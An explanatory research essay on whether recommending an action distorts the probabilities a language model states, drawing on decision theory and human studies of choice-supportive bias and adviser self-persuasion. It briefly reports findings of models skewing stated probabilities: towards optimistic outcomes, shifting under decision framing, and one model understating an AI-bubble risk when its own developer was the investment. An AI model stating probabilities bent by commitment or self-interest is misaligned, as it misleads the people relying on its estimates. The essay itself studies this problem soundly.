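# Does giving a recommendation change the probabilities an AI system states?

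## Probabilities, recommendations and what counts as distortion

A language model is an AI system, such as Claude or GPT, that answers requests in written text. People ask these systems how likely something is, such as whether a patient has an illness or a borrower will default, and what to do about it, often in the same message. A *probability report* is the number the model gives for how likely something is, or a phrase used in place of a number. A *recommendation* is a statement of what someone should do, which depends on the probabilities and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

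It would be a problem if giving advice distorted the probability a model states. A model that has just told someone to get treated might put the chance of illness higher than it otherwise would have, because the higher figure fits the advice better. There is some reason to worry about this, since language models grow more confident in an answer once they have given it, according to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), and a forecaster whose forecast determines what happens next can sometimes gain by misreporting. But to judge whether a probability has been distorted, we first need to define how it should relate to the advice.

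### From a probability to an action

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, treats probabilities and recommendations as separate things linked by a simple rule. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, leaving an ill patient untreated does 4, and the right decision in either case does none.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Treatment goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Withholding treatment goes wrong only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × 4. The two are equal at the *decision threshold*, the probability above which treatment is the better choice:

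threshold = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed illness) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

In medicine, the classic version of the formula is Pauker and Kassirer's, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone ill and H is the net harm of treating someone healthy. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer B/H from a person's threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

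Suppose a patient's probability of illness is 0.3. Treating has an expected loss of 0.7 and withholding treatment has an expected loss of 1.2, so the doctor should treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. The recommendation and the probability are consistent, but "you should have the treatment, and there is a 70% chance you don't need it" is awkward to say, and that awkwardness might lead an AI system to distort the probability it states.

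### What a distorted number costs

Suppose the adviser recommends treatment and then reports a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3. This doesn't harm the first patient, because both figures are above 0.2 and the advice was right either way.

Suppose a second reader has the same chance of illness but considers needless treatment and missed illness equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. This reader's threshold for accepting treatment is a probability of 0.5. If the system states its honest estimate of 0.3, the reader declines treatment, with an expected loss of 0.3. If it states 0.6 instead, the reader accepts treatment, and the true expected loss is 0.7. The distorted probability therefore harms people other than the one who asked for the advice, which makes the harm easy to miss.

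The loss of accuracy shows up in the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the true probability is 0.3, then:

- reporting 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21
- reporting 0.6 has an expected score of 0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.30

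The difference, 0.09, is the square of 0.3, the gap between the reported probability and the one the forecaster believes. The difference always equals the square of this gap, so the forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they believe. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

A good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions, though, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues. If the true probability is 0.18 and the adviser reports 0.22, the score worsens by only 0.0016, yet the first patient's decision changes from no treatment to treatment. The much larger error from 0.3 to 0.6 did not change that patient's decision.

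*Distortion* is a change in a stated probability that comes from commitment rather than new evidence about the event. *Commitment* means having given an answer, taken a side or recommended an action that later statements can agree with or contradict.

### The measures

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an adviser assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and about 30 turn out to be ill, the adviser is calibrated at 30%. If the adviser had assigned the same patients 60%, the stated probability would have been about 30 percentage points too high.

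*Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages such gaps. The analyst sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and weights the gaps by group size. If a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. A model that was underconfident by the same amount would also have an ECE of 0.1, because the measure ignores the direction of the gaps.

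*AUROC* is the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to two right answers, and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Adding 0.1 to all four confidences leaves AUROC unchanged because their order stays the same, so a study that measured only AUROC would miss an adviser who inflated every report equally.

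Researchers can also measure a language model's confidence in two ways. *Verbal confidence* is what the model writes when asked, such as "Canberra, 90%". *Log-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answer tokens, the small pieces of text that make up a reply. If the model gives the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.75, its log-probability confidence is 0.75, whatever it then writes. For answers of several tokens, an analyst has to combine the probabilities, for instance by taking their geometric mean, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

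There is good reason not to treat a model's log-probability confidence as its real opinion, or as a neutral baseline for the probabilities it states, because it can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average log-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

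Both kinds of confidence usually concern whether an *answer* is correct, which need not be the probability of the event. For the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness, an adviser might be 95% sure that "treat" is the right advice. If someone asks "how confident are you?" after the recommendation and reads the reply as the chance of illness, the recommendation will seem to have distorted the probability, but only because the question was ambiguous.

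### Changes that only look like distortion

An adviser can learn something while working out a recommendation. For example, an adviser might first estimate a risk of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, then study the same records more closely and find that 50 of them have a risk of 0.1 and 50 a risk of 0.5. The adviser recommends treatment only for the second group. Every stated probability has moved towards the recommendation, down for the untreated patients and up for the treated ones. If the adviser has read the records correctly, the new probabilities are calibrated, and the expected Brier score has improved from 0.21 to 0.17. Movement towards the recommendation therefore does not by itself show distortion, and one has to check whether the new probabilities fit the outcomes.

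A language model's reasoning affects the probabilities it reports. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about each case, then sampled repeated probability reports from each line. About half the variation in the reports on a given case came from which line of reasoning the model followed. A request for advice could therefore change the stated probability just by prompting extra reasoning.

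Thresholds can properly differ between users. Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula includes a weight for how heavily a patient counts the harms of treatment. If the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness counts the harm of a needless course as 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, and the right advice becomes "don't treat", even though the chance of illness is still 0.3. Doctors routinely reason this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The probability, however, should stay fixed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, state that a rational agent should use the same belief for all tasks that concern the same unknown, even if the costs or available actions differ. This is hard to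 check from verbal reports, because "high risk" can mean "high enough to act on", in which case the phrase may rightly change with the costs while the underlying probability does not.

Random variation can also produce a gap, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question with 0.25, then 0.3, then 0.4. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this gap without any distortion in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They compare one report made alongside a decision with the average of five reports made without one. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both settings, the expected absolute gap is √(2/π) × √(0.05² + 0.05²/5), or about 0.044, and only a larger gap needs another explanation.

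### The direct experiment

An experiment could separate these possibilities. A researcher collects cases with known outcomes that the model cannot have seen in training, such as medical records or recently settled forecasting questions, and assigns each case at random to one of three requests:

- the probability alone
- the probability, followed by a recommendation
- a recommendation, followed by the probability

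The researcher then scores the reports against what happened. Unlike a person, a model can also assess the same case under all three requests many times, in separate conversations with no shared memory, which lets the researcher account for random variation.

The probability-only group is needed because a model's stated probabilities can be skewed even when it gives no recommendation. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that a venture or plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. The answers from 14 models were skewed towards the good outcome, by between 4 and 17 points, and those from the other two were skewed towards the bad one. A model's values can also affect the probabilities it states. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance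 of the AI bubble popping when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI. Neither effect is distortion in the sense used here, but without a baseline either could be mistaken for it.

All three requests should state the costs. If the costs appear only when the researcher asks for advice, a shift in the stated probability might come from the mention of high stakes and not from the advice. Better still, the researcher can vary the costs at random. At a probability of 0.3, costs of 1 and 4 make "treat" correct, while costs of 1 and 1 make "don't treat" correct for the same patient. Suppose the probabilities reported after a recommendation average 0.4 under the first set of costs and 0.2 under the second. Learning cannot explain this gap, because randomly chosen costs contain no information about the patient. If the probability-only reports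 show no such gap under the same costs, commitment to the recommendation is the likely explanation.

Comparing the two orders is an imperfect test, because a model that writes its probability first may already have settled on its advice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning about moves in a simple grid game and forced it to choose. Its preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Choosing moves in a grid game is very different from advising a patient, but the finding suggests that models may not commit to their answers in the order they write them. A similar shift under both orders would therefore not be evidence against distortion, as long as both probabilities differed from the one the model states when it gives no recommendation.

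Small distortions would also take many cases to detect from outcomes. If every patient's true risk is 0.3 and giving advice raises the reported probability to 0.35, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0025. Outcomes are so noisy that this difference takes about 1,300 cases to reach two standard errors. The shift in the reports themselves would show up in far fewer cases, and a sensible study would look at both reports and outcomes.

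Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues ran the closest published test. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and asked six small models for a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence together with costs and two possible actions, and asked for a probability and a decision. Before any special training, the models' stated probabilities shifted by 0.10 to 0.27 beyond the noise floor. These shifts are large, since an upward move of 0.2 would take the patient at 0.3 to the second reader's threshold.

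It is harder to say whether the decision caused the shift. The costs and the request to decide were introduced together, so either could be responsible, and the models wrote the probability before the decision. The measure also ignores the direction of each shift, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities moved towards the chosen action, and it compares a model's reports with each other instead of with outcomes. The results are good evidence that a decision problem can change the probabilities small models state, but only suggestive evidence about the effect of giving advice.

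## People who choose: confidence before and after a decision

Long before language models existed, psychologists tested whether commitment changes judgement, mostly by having people choose something for themselves and then asking what they thought of it. Many of these experiments seemed to show *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to judge an option more favourably, or as more likely to be correct, because one has chosen it. It is hard to show that the choice itself causes the change in judgement, and the early experiments did not do so.

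### Toasters and horses

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) reports the classic experiment. In it, 225 female psychology students rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them then chose one of two articles to keep, and rated all eight again. Some students chose between two articles they had rated almost equally, and read nothing further about either. Their rating of the chosen article rose by 0.26 points on average and their rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after Brehm corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle. Another 30 students received an article as a gift instead of choosing one. Their corrected rating of it did not change, so owning the article could not explain the gain.

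Brehm explained this with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. Someone who picks the toaster has to accept its faults and give up the lamp's merits. This is uncomfortable, and thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp relieves the discomfort. The theory predicts larger changes after close choices. Brehm's results were in that direction, but the difference was statistically significant only among students who had read a report on the two articles before rating them again.

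In 1968 Knox and Inkster studied probability judgments rather than preferences. They asked people at a racetrack to rate the chance that their horse would win, some just before betting and others just after. Those who had already bet were more optimistic, as Brownstein recounts in *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions* (2003). Bettors learn nothing new about the horse by placing a bet, so the difference looks very much like distortion.

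*Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) replicated the racetrack result by interviewing visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they committed to playing a game of chance. At the racetrack, the second group might have been more confident because they had a little longer to study the horses, but extra study would not help in a game of chance. Both experiments compared different people, however, and some of those interviewed beforehand may have been about to back out. The people who went through with the bet could therefore have been more confident all along.

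### What a choice reveals

In 2010, Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that a problem of this kind affects Brehm's whole method. They proved that ratings will appear to move towards people's choices even if nobody's preferences change, provided that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and choices depend at least partly on preferences. Almost everyone would accept both conditions.

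Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster one point above a lamp. Their preferences are stable, so when they rate the two again, the gap still averages one point. Between the two ratings, 75 of them choose the toaster and 25 choose the lamp. Those who chose the toaster probably liked it more than their first ratings showed, and those who chose the lamp probably never preferred the toaster by as much as a point. Say that in the second ratings the toaster leads by 1.4 points in the first group and trails by 0.2 in the second, which keeps the average across all 100 people at one point. The ratings have then shifted toward the chosen article by 0.4 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second, an average of 0.6 points per person, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

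Brehm's gift group doesn't solve this. He left out 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower, but he couldn't leave out the equivalent people from the gift group because nobody in that group made a choice. He was reassured that the 48 students' ratings had, if anything, also moved towards their choices. But in the example above, the ratings of the 25 people who chose the lamp also move towards their choice.

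The same reasoning undermines an experiment in which Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds three stickers the children liked equally. Children who had chosen sticker A over B then chose between B and C, and took B only 37% of the time, as they might if rejecting B had made them like it less. Chen and Risen expect a figure close to a third even without any change of preference if the children had slight preferences to begin with, because B beats C in only one of the three rankings in which A beats B.

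To measure how much of the effect came from choosing itself, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking and half after it. Those who chose last did not know a choice was coming, so it could not have influenced their rankings. In that group, the chosen print still gained 1.75 places on the rejected one, compared with 2.20 in the group that chose earlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, they promised 100 students the print they picked so that the choice would matter more. The gain was 0.94 places for students who chose last and 1.94 for those who chose earlier, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.06). Taken at face value, choosing itself accounts for about a fifth of the apparent effect in the first experiment and about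 half in the second.

### Misleading people about what they chose

A cleaner test makes people believe they chose something they did not, so their earlier preferences cannot explain any later preference for it. Johansson (2013) did this with *choice blindness*, a technique in which an experimenter hands people the option they rejected as if they had picked it, and many fail to notice. Participants who chose between faces were more likely to pick the initially rejected faces in later choices, and also rated them as more attractive when judging each face on its own. This is much better evidence than Brehm's that making a choice, or believing one has made it, can change a preference.

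In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked 172 Princeton students to choose between two imaginary roommates, each with five good features and five bad ones. After a five-minute filler task, the students saw a list of features and said which roommate each belonged to. Six of the features belonged to neither. Students' answers favoured the roommate they had chosen by 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.38 on those six features alone. The bias was smaller, but still present, when other groups chose between job candidates or blind dates.

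On its own, this result is open to Chen and Risen's objection, because a student who liked one roommate from the start might both choose that roommate and think of them whenever a pleasant feature came up. Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, avoided this problem by falsely telling some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected. These participants remembered the option they believed they had chosen more favourably.

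This could matter a great deal for a doctor who recommends treatment and estimates the risk from memory a week later. It matters less for anyone who can reread the records, as a language model usually can when the records are still in the conversation.

### How a verdict can shift an estimate

An experimenter can measure the error in someone's estimate of an angle, but not in their rating of how much they like a toaster, because only the angle has a correct value. Experiments on perception show very precisely how a yes-or-no judgement relates to the numerical estimate that follows it.

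Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*, showed six people a field of dots, most of them moving at random. The participants said whether the overall motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of a marked boundary, and on about 30% of trials they then estimated its direction. Each completed roughly 8,000 trials. Their estimates fell on the side they had just chosen but too far from the boundary, and the error was largest when the motion was weak or its direction was close to the boundary.

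Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, found the same pattern with tilted lines and proposed a model to explain it. In the model, people treat their own verdict as a fact when they make the estimate. It works as follows:

1. The observer sees the lines and forms a noisy impression of their angle, say 2 degrees clockwise of the boundary, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees.
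2. The observer works out which side is more probable. If all angles were equally likely beforehand, the chance of clockwise is about 63%, so the answer is "clockwise".
3. The lines have disappeared by the time the observer estimates the angle, so the estimate relies on a memory of the impression, which adds some noise.
4. The observer rules out every anticlockwise angle, although the chance that the verdict was wrong is 37%.
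5. The observer reports the average of the angles that remain. Leaving aside the memory noise, this is about 5.6 degrees, when the best estimate was 2.

Luu and Stocker did not test probability reports, but the same process could distort them. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's risk of illness is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The average, 0.3, is above the treatment threshold of 0.2, so the doctor recommends treatment. If the doctor then reasons as though the recommendation must be right, they rule out 0.1 and the stated risk rises to 0.4. The model also predicts that estimates should move away from the threshold, most of all when the evidence is weak.

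In one of Luu and Stocker's experiments, a cue that was always right told participants which side was correct, so they did not have to judge it themselves. Their estimates showed nearly the same bias as when the same five people had judged the side for themselves. Participants' estimates also contradicted the verdict on only about 4% of trials, mostly because of slips such as pressing the wrong button. Luu and Stocker calculated that memory noise would have produced far more contradictions if people had made the two judgements separately.

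This behaviour is partly rational. Someone who has half forgotten the lines can learn something from remembering their verdict, because they reached it when their impression was fresher. The mistake is to treat the verdict as certain. The verdict also adds nothing if the person can still see the evidence.

Jazayeri and Movshon proposed instead that the brain gives most weight to the neurons that best tell the two sides apart, and uses the same weighted signal for both the verdict and the estimate. The two would then agree without the verdict influencing the estimate. Luu and Stocker accept that their own experiments may not rule this out, but they think another laboratory's results are harder to explain this way. Experimenters there moved the boundary by six degrees just before the estimate, without participants noticing, and the estimates moved with it. Those participants had not stated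 a verdict, so if the self-consistency model is right, a silent judgement is enough to bias an estimate.

Asking people how sure they are might not reveal the bias. In two experiments, Caziot and Mamassian (2021, *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*) biased what people perceived and found that participants' confidence followed their biased perceptions, and that they were unaware of how biased they were.

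### Evidence that arrives before and after the decision

In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) studied how people use evidence that arrives after they make a judgement. Thirty people saw sequences of twelve discs and estimated the centre of the distribution the discs came from. After six discs, they either judged whether the centre was to the left or right of a line, or saw a cue that was correct 75% of the time. The next discs had more influence on the final estimate if they agreed with the judgement or cue. This effect was stronger for people's own judgements than for the cue, even though the judgements were correct less often in the trials analysed (59% against 67%).

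Brain recordings suggested that people had registered the contrary evidence. Activity in their parietal cortex, a region that handles visual position, contained precise information about the discs that disagreed with their earlier judgement, but less of that information carried through to their estimates. This is mildly encouraging, because the evidence they underused is still available to them.

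Distortion can also start before a decision. Russo and colleagues studied how people interpret new evidence in favour of whichever option is currently leading, and Brownstein looked for a similar effect in betting. His participants read about horses in a simulated race and rated each one's chance of winning three times before betting and once after. Their ratings of the horse they eventually backed rose before the bet and again straight after it. This happened even among people who did not expect to bet, and the effect was stronger among experts.

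Brownstein explains this as a search for coherence. A favorable fact about one horse raises its estimated chance of winning, which makes other favorable facts about it more convincing and favorable facts about its rivals less so. A small early difference in the estimates can therefore grow without any new information.

But his results don't prove this. People tend to bet on the horse they have come to rate most highly. If their opinions changed at random, the horse they backed would still usually be one whose ratings had risen, for much the same reason Chen and Risen gave. The experts may also have learned more from what they read. An experiment that chose the early leader at random, for instance by shuffling the order of the facts, would be more convincing.

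### Which explanation would apply to an adviser?

Discomfort, consistency, selective weighting and memory can all produce the same shift, but under different conditions. Discomfort should depend on people having made the choice themselves and having something to lose by it. That fits the racetrack result well, but it cannot easily explain why a cue biased estimates about as much as people's own verdicts did in Luu and Stocker's experiment. Consistency requires only a verdict that the person accepts. Selective weighting requires evidence to weigh after a favourite has emerged, and memory matters only if the person can no longer check the facts.

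The remedies differ too. Rereading the records would correct a faulty memory, but would not help much if the person discounts any evidence that contradicts the verdict. Getting the probability from someone who has neither made the decision nor heard about it should guard against all four.

These participants chose their own toasters and bet their own money rather than advising others, so any discomfort they felt may be stronger than an adviser's. But the consistency explanation can still apply to an adviser, because it requires only an earlier verdict that an honest probability might seem to contradict.

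## People who advise: what recommending does to the adviser's beliefs

In some experiments, people are more even-handed when advising others than when choosing for themselves, as one might expect, since advisers don't receive the item they recommend. But this advantage is easily lost, and advisers who stand to gain from a particular recommendation can come to believe in it.

### How advisers look at the evidence

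In *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place*, Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005) gave students in Munich a choice between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket. Some chose for themselves. Others interviewed a fellow student for a few minutes, then picked the present they thought that student would prefer, either as a recommendation the student could ignore or as a decision the student had to accept. Everyone made a provisional choice, then saw 16 short headings, half of them favourable to that choice, and decided which to read about in full.

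On average, people choosing for themselves asked for 3.0 more supporting items than opposing ones. This surplus was smaller for advisers who only made a recommendation (1.6) and largest for advisers whose decision was binding (4.2).

The binding advisers seem to have been collecting reasons to give the client. In a second experiment, Jonas and colleagues told half the advisers that they would not meet the client again and so would not have to explain themselves. Binding advisers in this group asked for 1.2 more items of evidence against their choice than for it, while those who expected to explain themselves still asked for 2.1 more items for it than against it. Advisers who only recommended asked for about one more supporting item than opposing item, whether or not they expected to explain themselves.

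The groups had only 14 to 30 people each, and the experiments measured what people chose to read, not what they believed afterwards. Someone can read one-sidedly and still give an honest probability by allowing for it. Balanced reading doesn't guarantee an honest report either. In an earlier study by Jonas and Frey, which Jonas and colleagues describe, people playing travel agents searched fairly evenly but then passed on more information in favour of their recommendation than against it. People advising as friends passed on both kinds. The travel agents would have had the same reason to skew a probability if a client had asked for one.

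Advisers also weigh features differently from choosers. Kray and Gonzalez (1999) found that, in decisions about careers and courses, choosers considered more information and weighed an option's features more evenly than advisers did. Advisers tended to judge by a single feature that people generally regard as important, according to the summary of the study in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012). This doesn't contradict the champagne experiment, because an adviser can read both sides of a question and still care mostly about one feature.

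Danziger and colleagues asked 115 students either to choose a partner for an assignment or to recommend one to someone else. One candidate, Ben, was punctual but did not always make people feel comfortable expressing their views, and the other, Adam, was the reverse. Among the advisers, 76% picked Adam, compared with 52% of the choosers. Both groups had read the same descriptions, but the advisers rated a pleasant atmosphere as more important, and punctuality as less important, than the choosers did. People can therefore recommend something they would not choose themselves without any difference in belief, so a recommendation alone is not enough to infer a probability.

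### When one recommendation pays more

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, offered some advisers a small bonus for recommending the riskiest of three investments, which few people would want for themselves. More than half of these advisers recommended it, while almost nobody in the control group did. All the advisers then chose an investment for themselves, with no bonus. Just under 10% of the control group took the risky one, but advisers who had been offered the bonus took it almost three times as often. When the advisers advised a second client, again without a bonus, those who had been offered one earlier recommended the risky investment 30% of the time, while the control group almost never did.

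Chen and Gesche explain this by self-image. Advisers who stop recommending the risky investment as soon as the bonus ends have to admit to themselves that they recommended it for the bonus. They can avoid this by deciding that the investment is good after all.

This is plausible, but the results don't isolate the motive. Advisers might also treat their first recommendation as probably sound, even with no self-image to protect, much as people in Luu and Stocker's model treat their own verdicts as facts. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about probabilities. The advisers knew each investment's possible earnings and the chances of getting them, so the change was in how attractive they found a known risk.

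Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen (2020) came closer to measuring a belief about the client. They told advisers about a commission on one of two investments, either before or after the advisers reviewed both. Learning of the commission first should make it easier for advisers to persuade themselves that the investment with the commission is better, because they can still interpret the evidence to suit it. Advisers who learned of it first were more likely to believe that the client would prefer that investment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, put the difference at 34 percentage points, although their table appears to label the two groups the wrong way round.

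The difference is very large, but Gneezy and colleagues did not pay people to state this belief accurately. Some advisers may have been making an excuse for their advice rather than reporting what they thought. The result still suggests that, as a simple precaution, advisers should assess the evidence before learning which recommendation pays.

The prospect of persuading someone can make people more confident, even when being wrong loses them money. In *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele told some people that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. They measured beliefs by having people bet on their own performance. Those who knew about the persuasion task beforehand became about 6 percentage points more confident, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. Self-deception may therefore be useful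 to an adviser, which would help explain why it persists.

### Debaters who argue a side at random

An assigned role can shift beliefs even without a commission. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. The debaters know that the assignment is random, so it is no evidence of which side is right. And because they don't choose their side, the objection that Chen and Risen raised against Brehm doesn't apply.

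The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before speaking, they gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true. One statement, for a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of border-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Schwardmann and colleagues rewarded accuracy by making each debater's chance of a prize equal to one minus the Brier score.

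Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After preparing, each side gave higher probabilities to the statements that helped it, and the two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points. They also differed by 5.9 points on the chance that the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms.

At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, the same factual questions as the debaters. The adjudicators' average was 54.6%, compared with 60.5% and 51.5% for the two groups of debaters. The average shift was therefore between about 3 and 6 points, less than the full 9-point gap between the groups. A shift of that size would rarely change a decision unless the probability was already close to the threshold.

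An hour of debate did little to bring the sides together. Afterwards they were 5.1 points apart on the facts and 7.9 on the chance of winning. The second figure comes only from the online competitions, where the gap beforehand was 6.9, so the comparable increase was 1 point. Neither change was statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a halving of the factual gap, but could easily have missed a smaller fall. The debaters had been listening, since they could think of more arguments for the other side afterwards (3.5, up from 2.8). The next day, the factual gap was still about 80% of its size straight after the debates.

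Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not measurably reduce the shift in debaters' factual beliefs. Experience seems to have helped more, with a gap of 10.0 points among less experienced debaters and 4.1 among more experienced ones, but it made no difference to their opinions about which side would win.

The debaters' Brier scores were also about 0.04 worse than the adjudicators'. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute this to self-persuasion, but most of the gap probably has another cause. Sides were assigned at random, so a 5-point shift was about as likely to move a debater closer to the truth as further from it, and on average it would worsen the score by only 0.0025. Either some debaters shifted far more than the average, or the adjudicators knew more.

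Lopsided preparation explains part of the shift. Debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in opinions about which side would win. After spending 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side, the debaters apparently did not allow enough for the reasons they would have found on the other.

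An adviser, unlike a debater, is free to recommend whatever the evidence supports. But an adviser who has chosen a recommendation and has to explain it will also look for reasons that support it, as the binding advisers in Munich did.

### Clients who prefer certainty

An adviser can also state a probability they do not believe, because clients like it better. Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) describes three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, with probabilities that were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Stone's explanation, in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), is that people assume a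 more confident adviser knows more and has been right more often, even when this is false.

Advisers who compete for clients have a reason to exaggerate their certainty. Radzevick and Moore (2011) found in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* that competition in such a market made advisers more overconfident. This pressure pushes stated probabilities towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which may not support the recommended action. For example, a doctor who recommends treatment at a 0.3 chance of illness would sound more certain by saying 0.1, but that would undermine the advice.

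Some clients don't reward advisers for exaggerating their confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless there are signs that the outcome is nearly certain. Advisers could even appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, if their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This is encouraging because an honest forecaster's confidence should vary with the evidence.

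Clients may also penalise advisers for changing their minds. In experiments by Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), people distrusted advisers who kept repeating the same advice, thinking them biased, and those who revised it, thinking they knew little. People were substantially more willing to follow advice from an algorithm, so an AI system may have less to lose than a human expert by correcting itself.

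### When one kind of error is worse

The consequences of misjudging a risk can affect the probability people state before anyone has recommended anything. Weber argued in 1994 that when overestimating and underestimating a risk have unequal consequences, people shade their estimates towards the safer error. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) displayed the probability to participants, who still judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. Harris and colleagues also explain this by the unequal consequences of the two errors, and do not conclude that people are inherently pessimistic about bad events.

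Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's risk of illness is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and considers it four times as bad to understate the risk as to overstate it by the same amount. Stating the average, 0.15, has an expected penalty of (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or about 0.17. Stating 0.25 can only overstate the risk, and its expected penalty is (0.2 + 0.1)/3, or 0.10. By this standard, the doctor does better to state 0.25.

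The treatment threshold of 0.2 already accounts for the costs, so adjusting the probability for them counts them twice. At the honest estimate of 0.15, the patient should go without treatment, for an expected loss of 0.6. A patient who hears 0.25 will accept treatment, which raises the expected loss to 0.85.

This is not distortion in the sense used here, because it requires no commitment. But the two are easy to confuse, since people who ask for advice usually mention what is at stake.

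### Effects that need no self-interest

Chen and Gesche's explanation applies only to advisers who want to think well of themselves, and a commission matters only to advisers who want the money. A language model earns no commission. A company could instruct a model to favour its products, but the human experiments provide little evidence about whether this would change the model's probabilities as well as its advice.

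The demand for certainty could make a model's stated probabilities more extreme even if the model has no interest in its reputation, because the people who rate its answers during training may prefer confident ones. The harm an outcome would cause could also inflate the probability a model gives it, without any self-interest, if the model has learned from human writing to describe dangerous things as likely. Either effect could appear even when the model gives no recommendation.

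Of these effects, the one from arguing a single side seems the most likely to carry over to advice from a model. When a model recommends treatment and explains why, it fills the conversation with reasons to treat. If it then estimates the chance of illness from the whole conversation, without allowing for the fact that it wrote those reasons to support its advice, the estimate will be too high. Asking it for the opposing arguments afterwards might not be enough to correct this, since the debaters heard the other side for an hour and remained about as far apart as before.

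## When a model sees its own earlier answer

Choice-supportive bias is hard to isolate in people because they remember what they have just chosen. A language model has no record of its answer outside the conversation, so a researcher can delete the answer and ask again.

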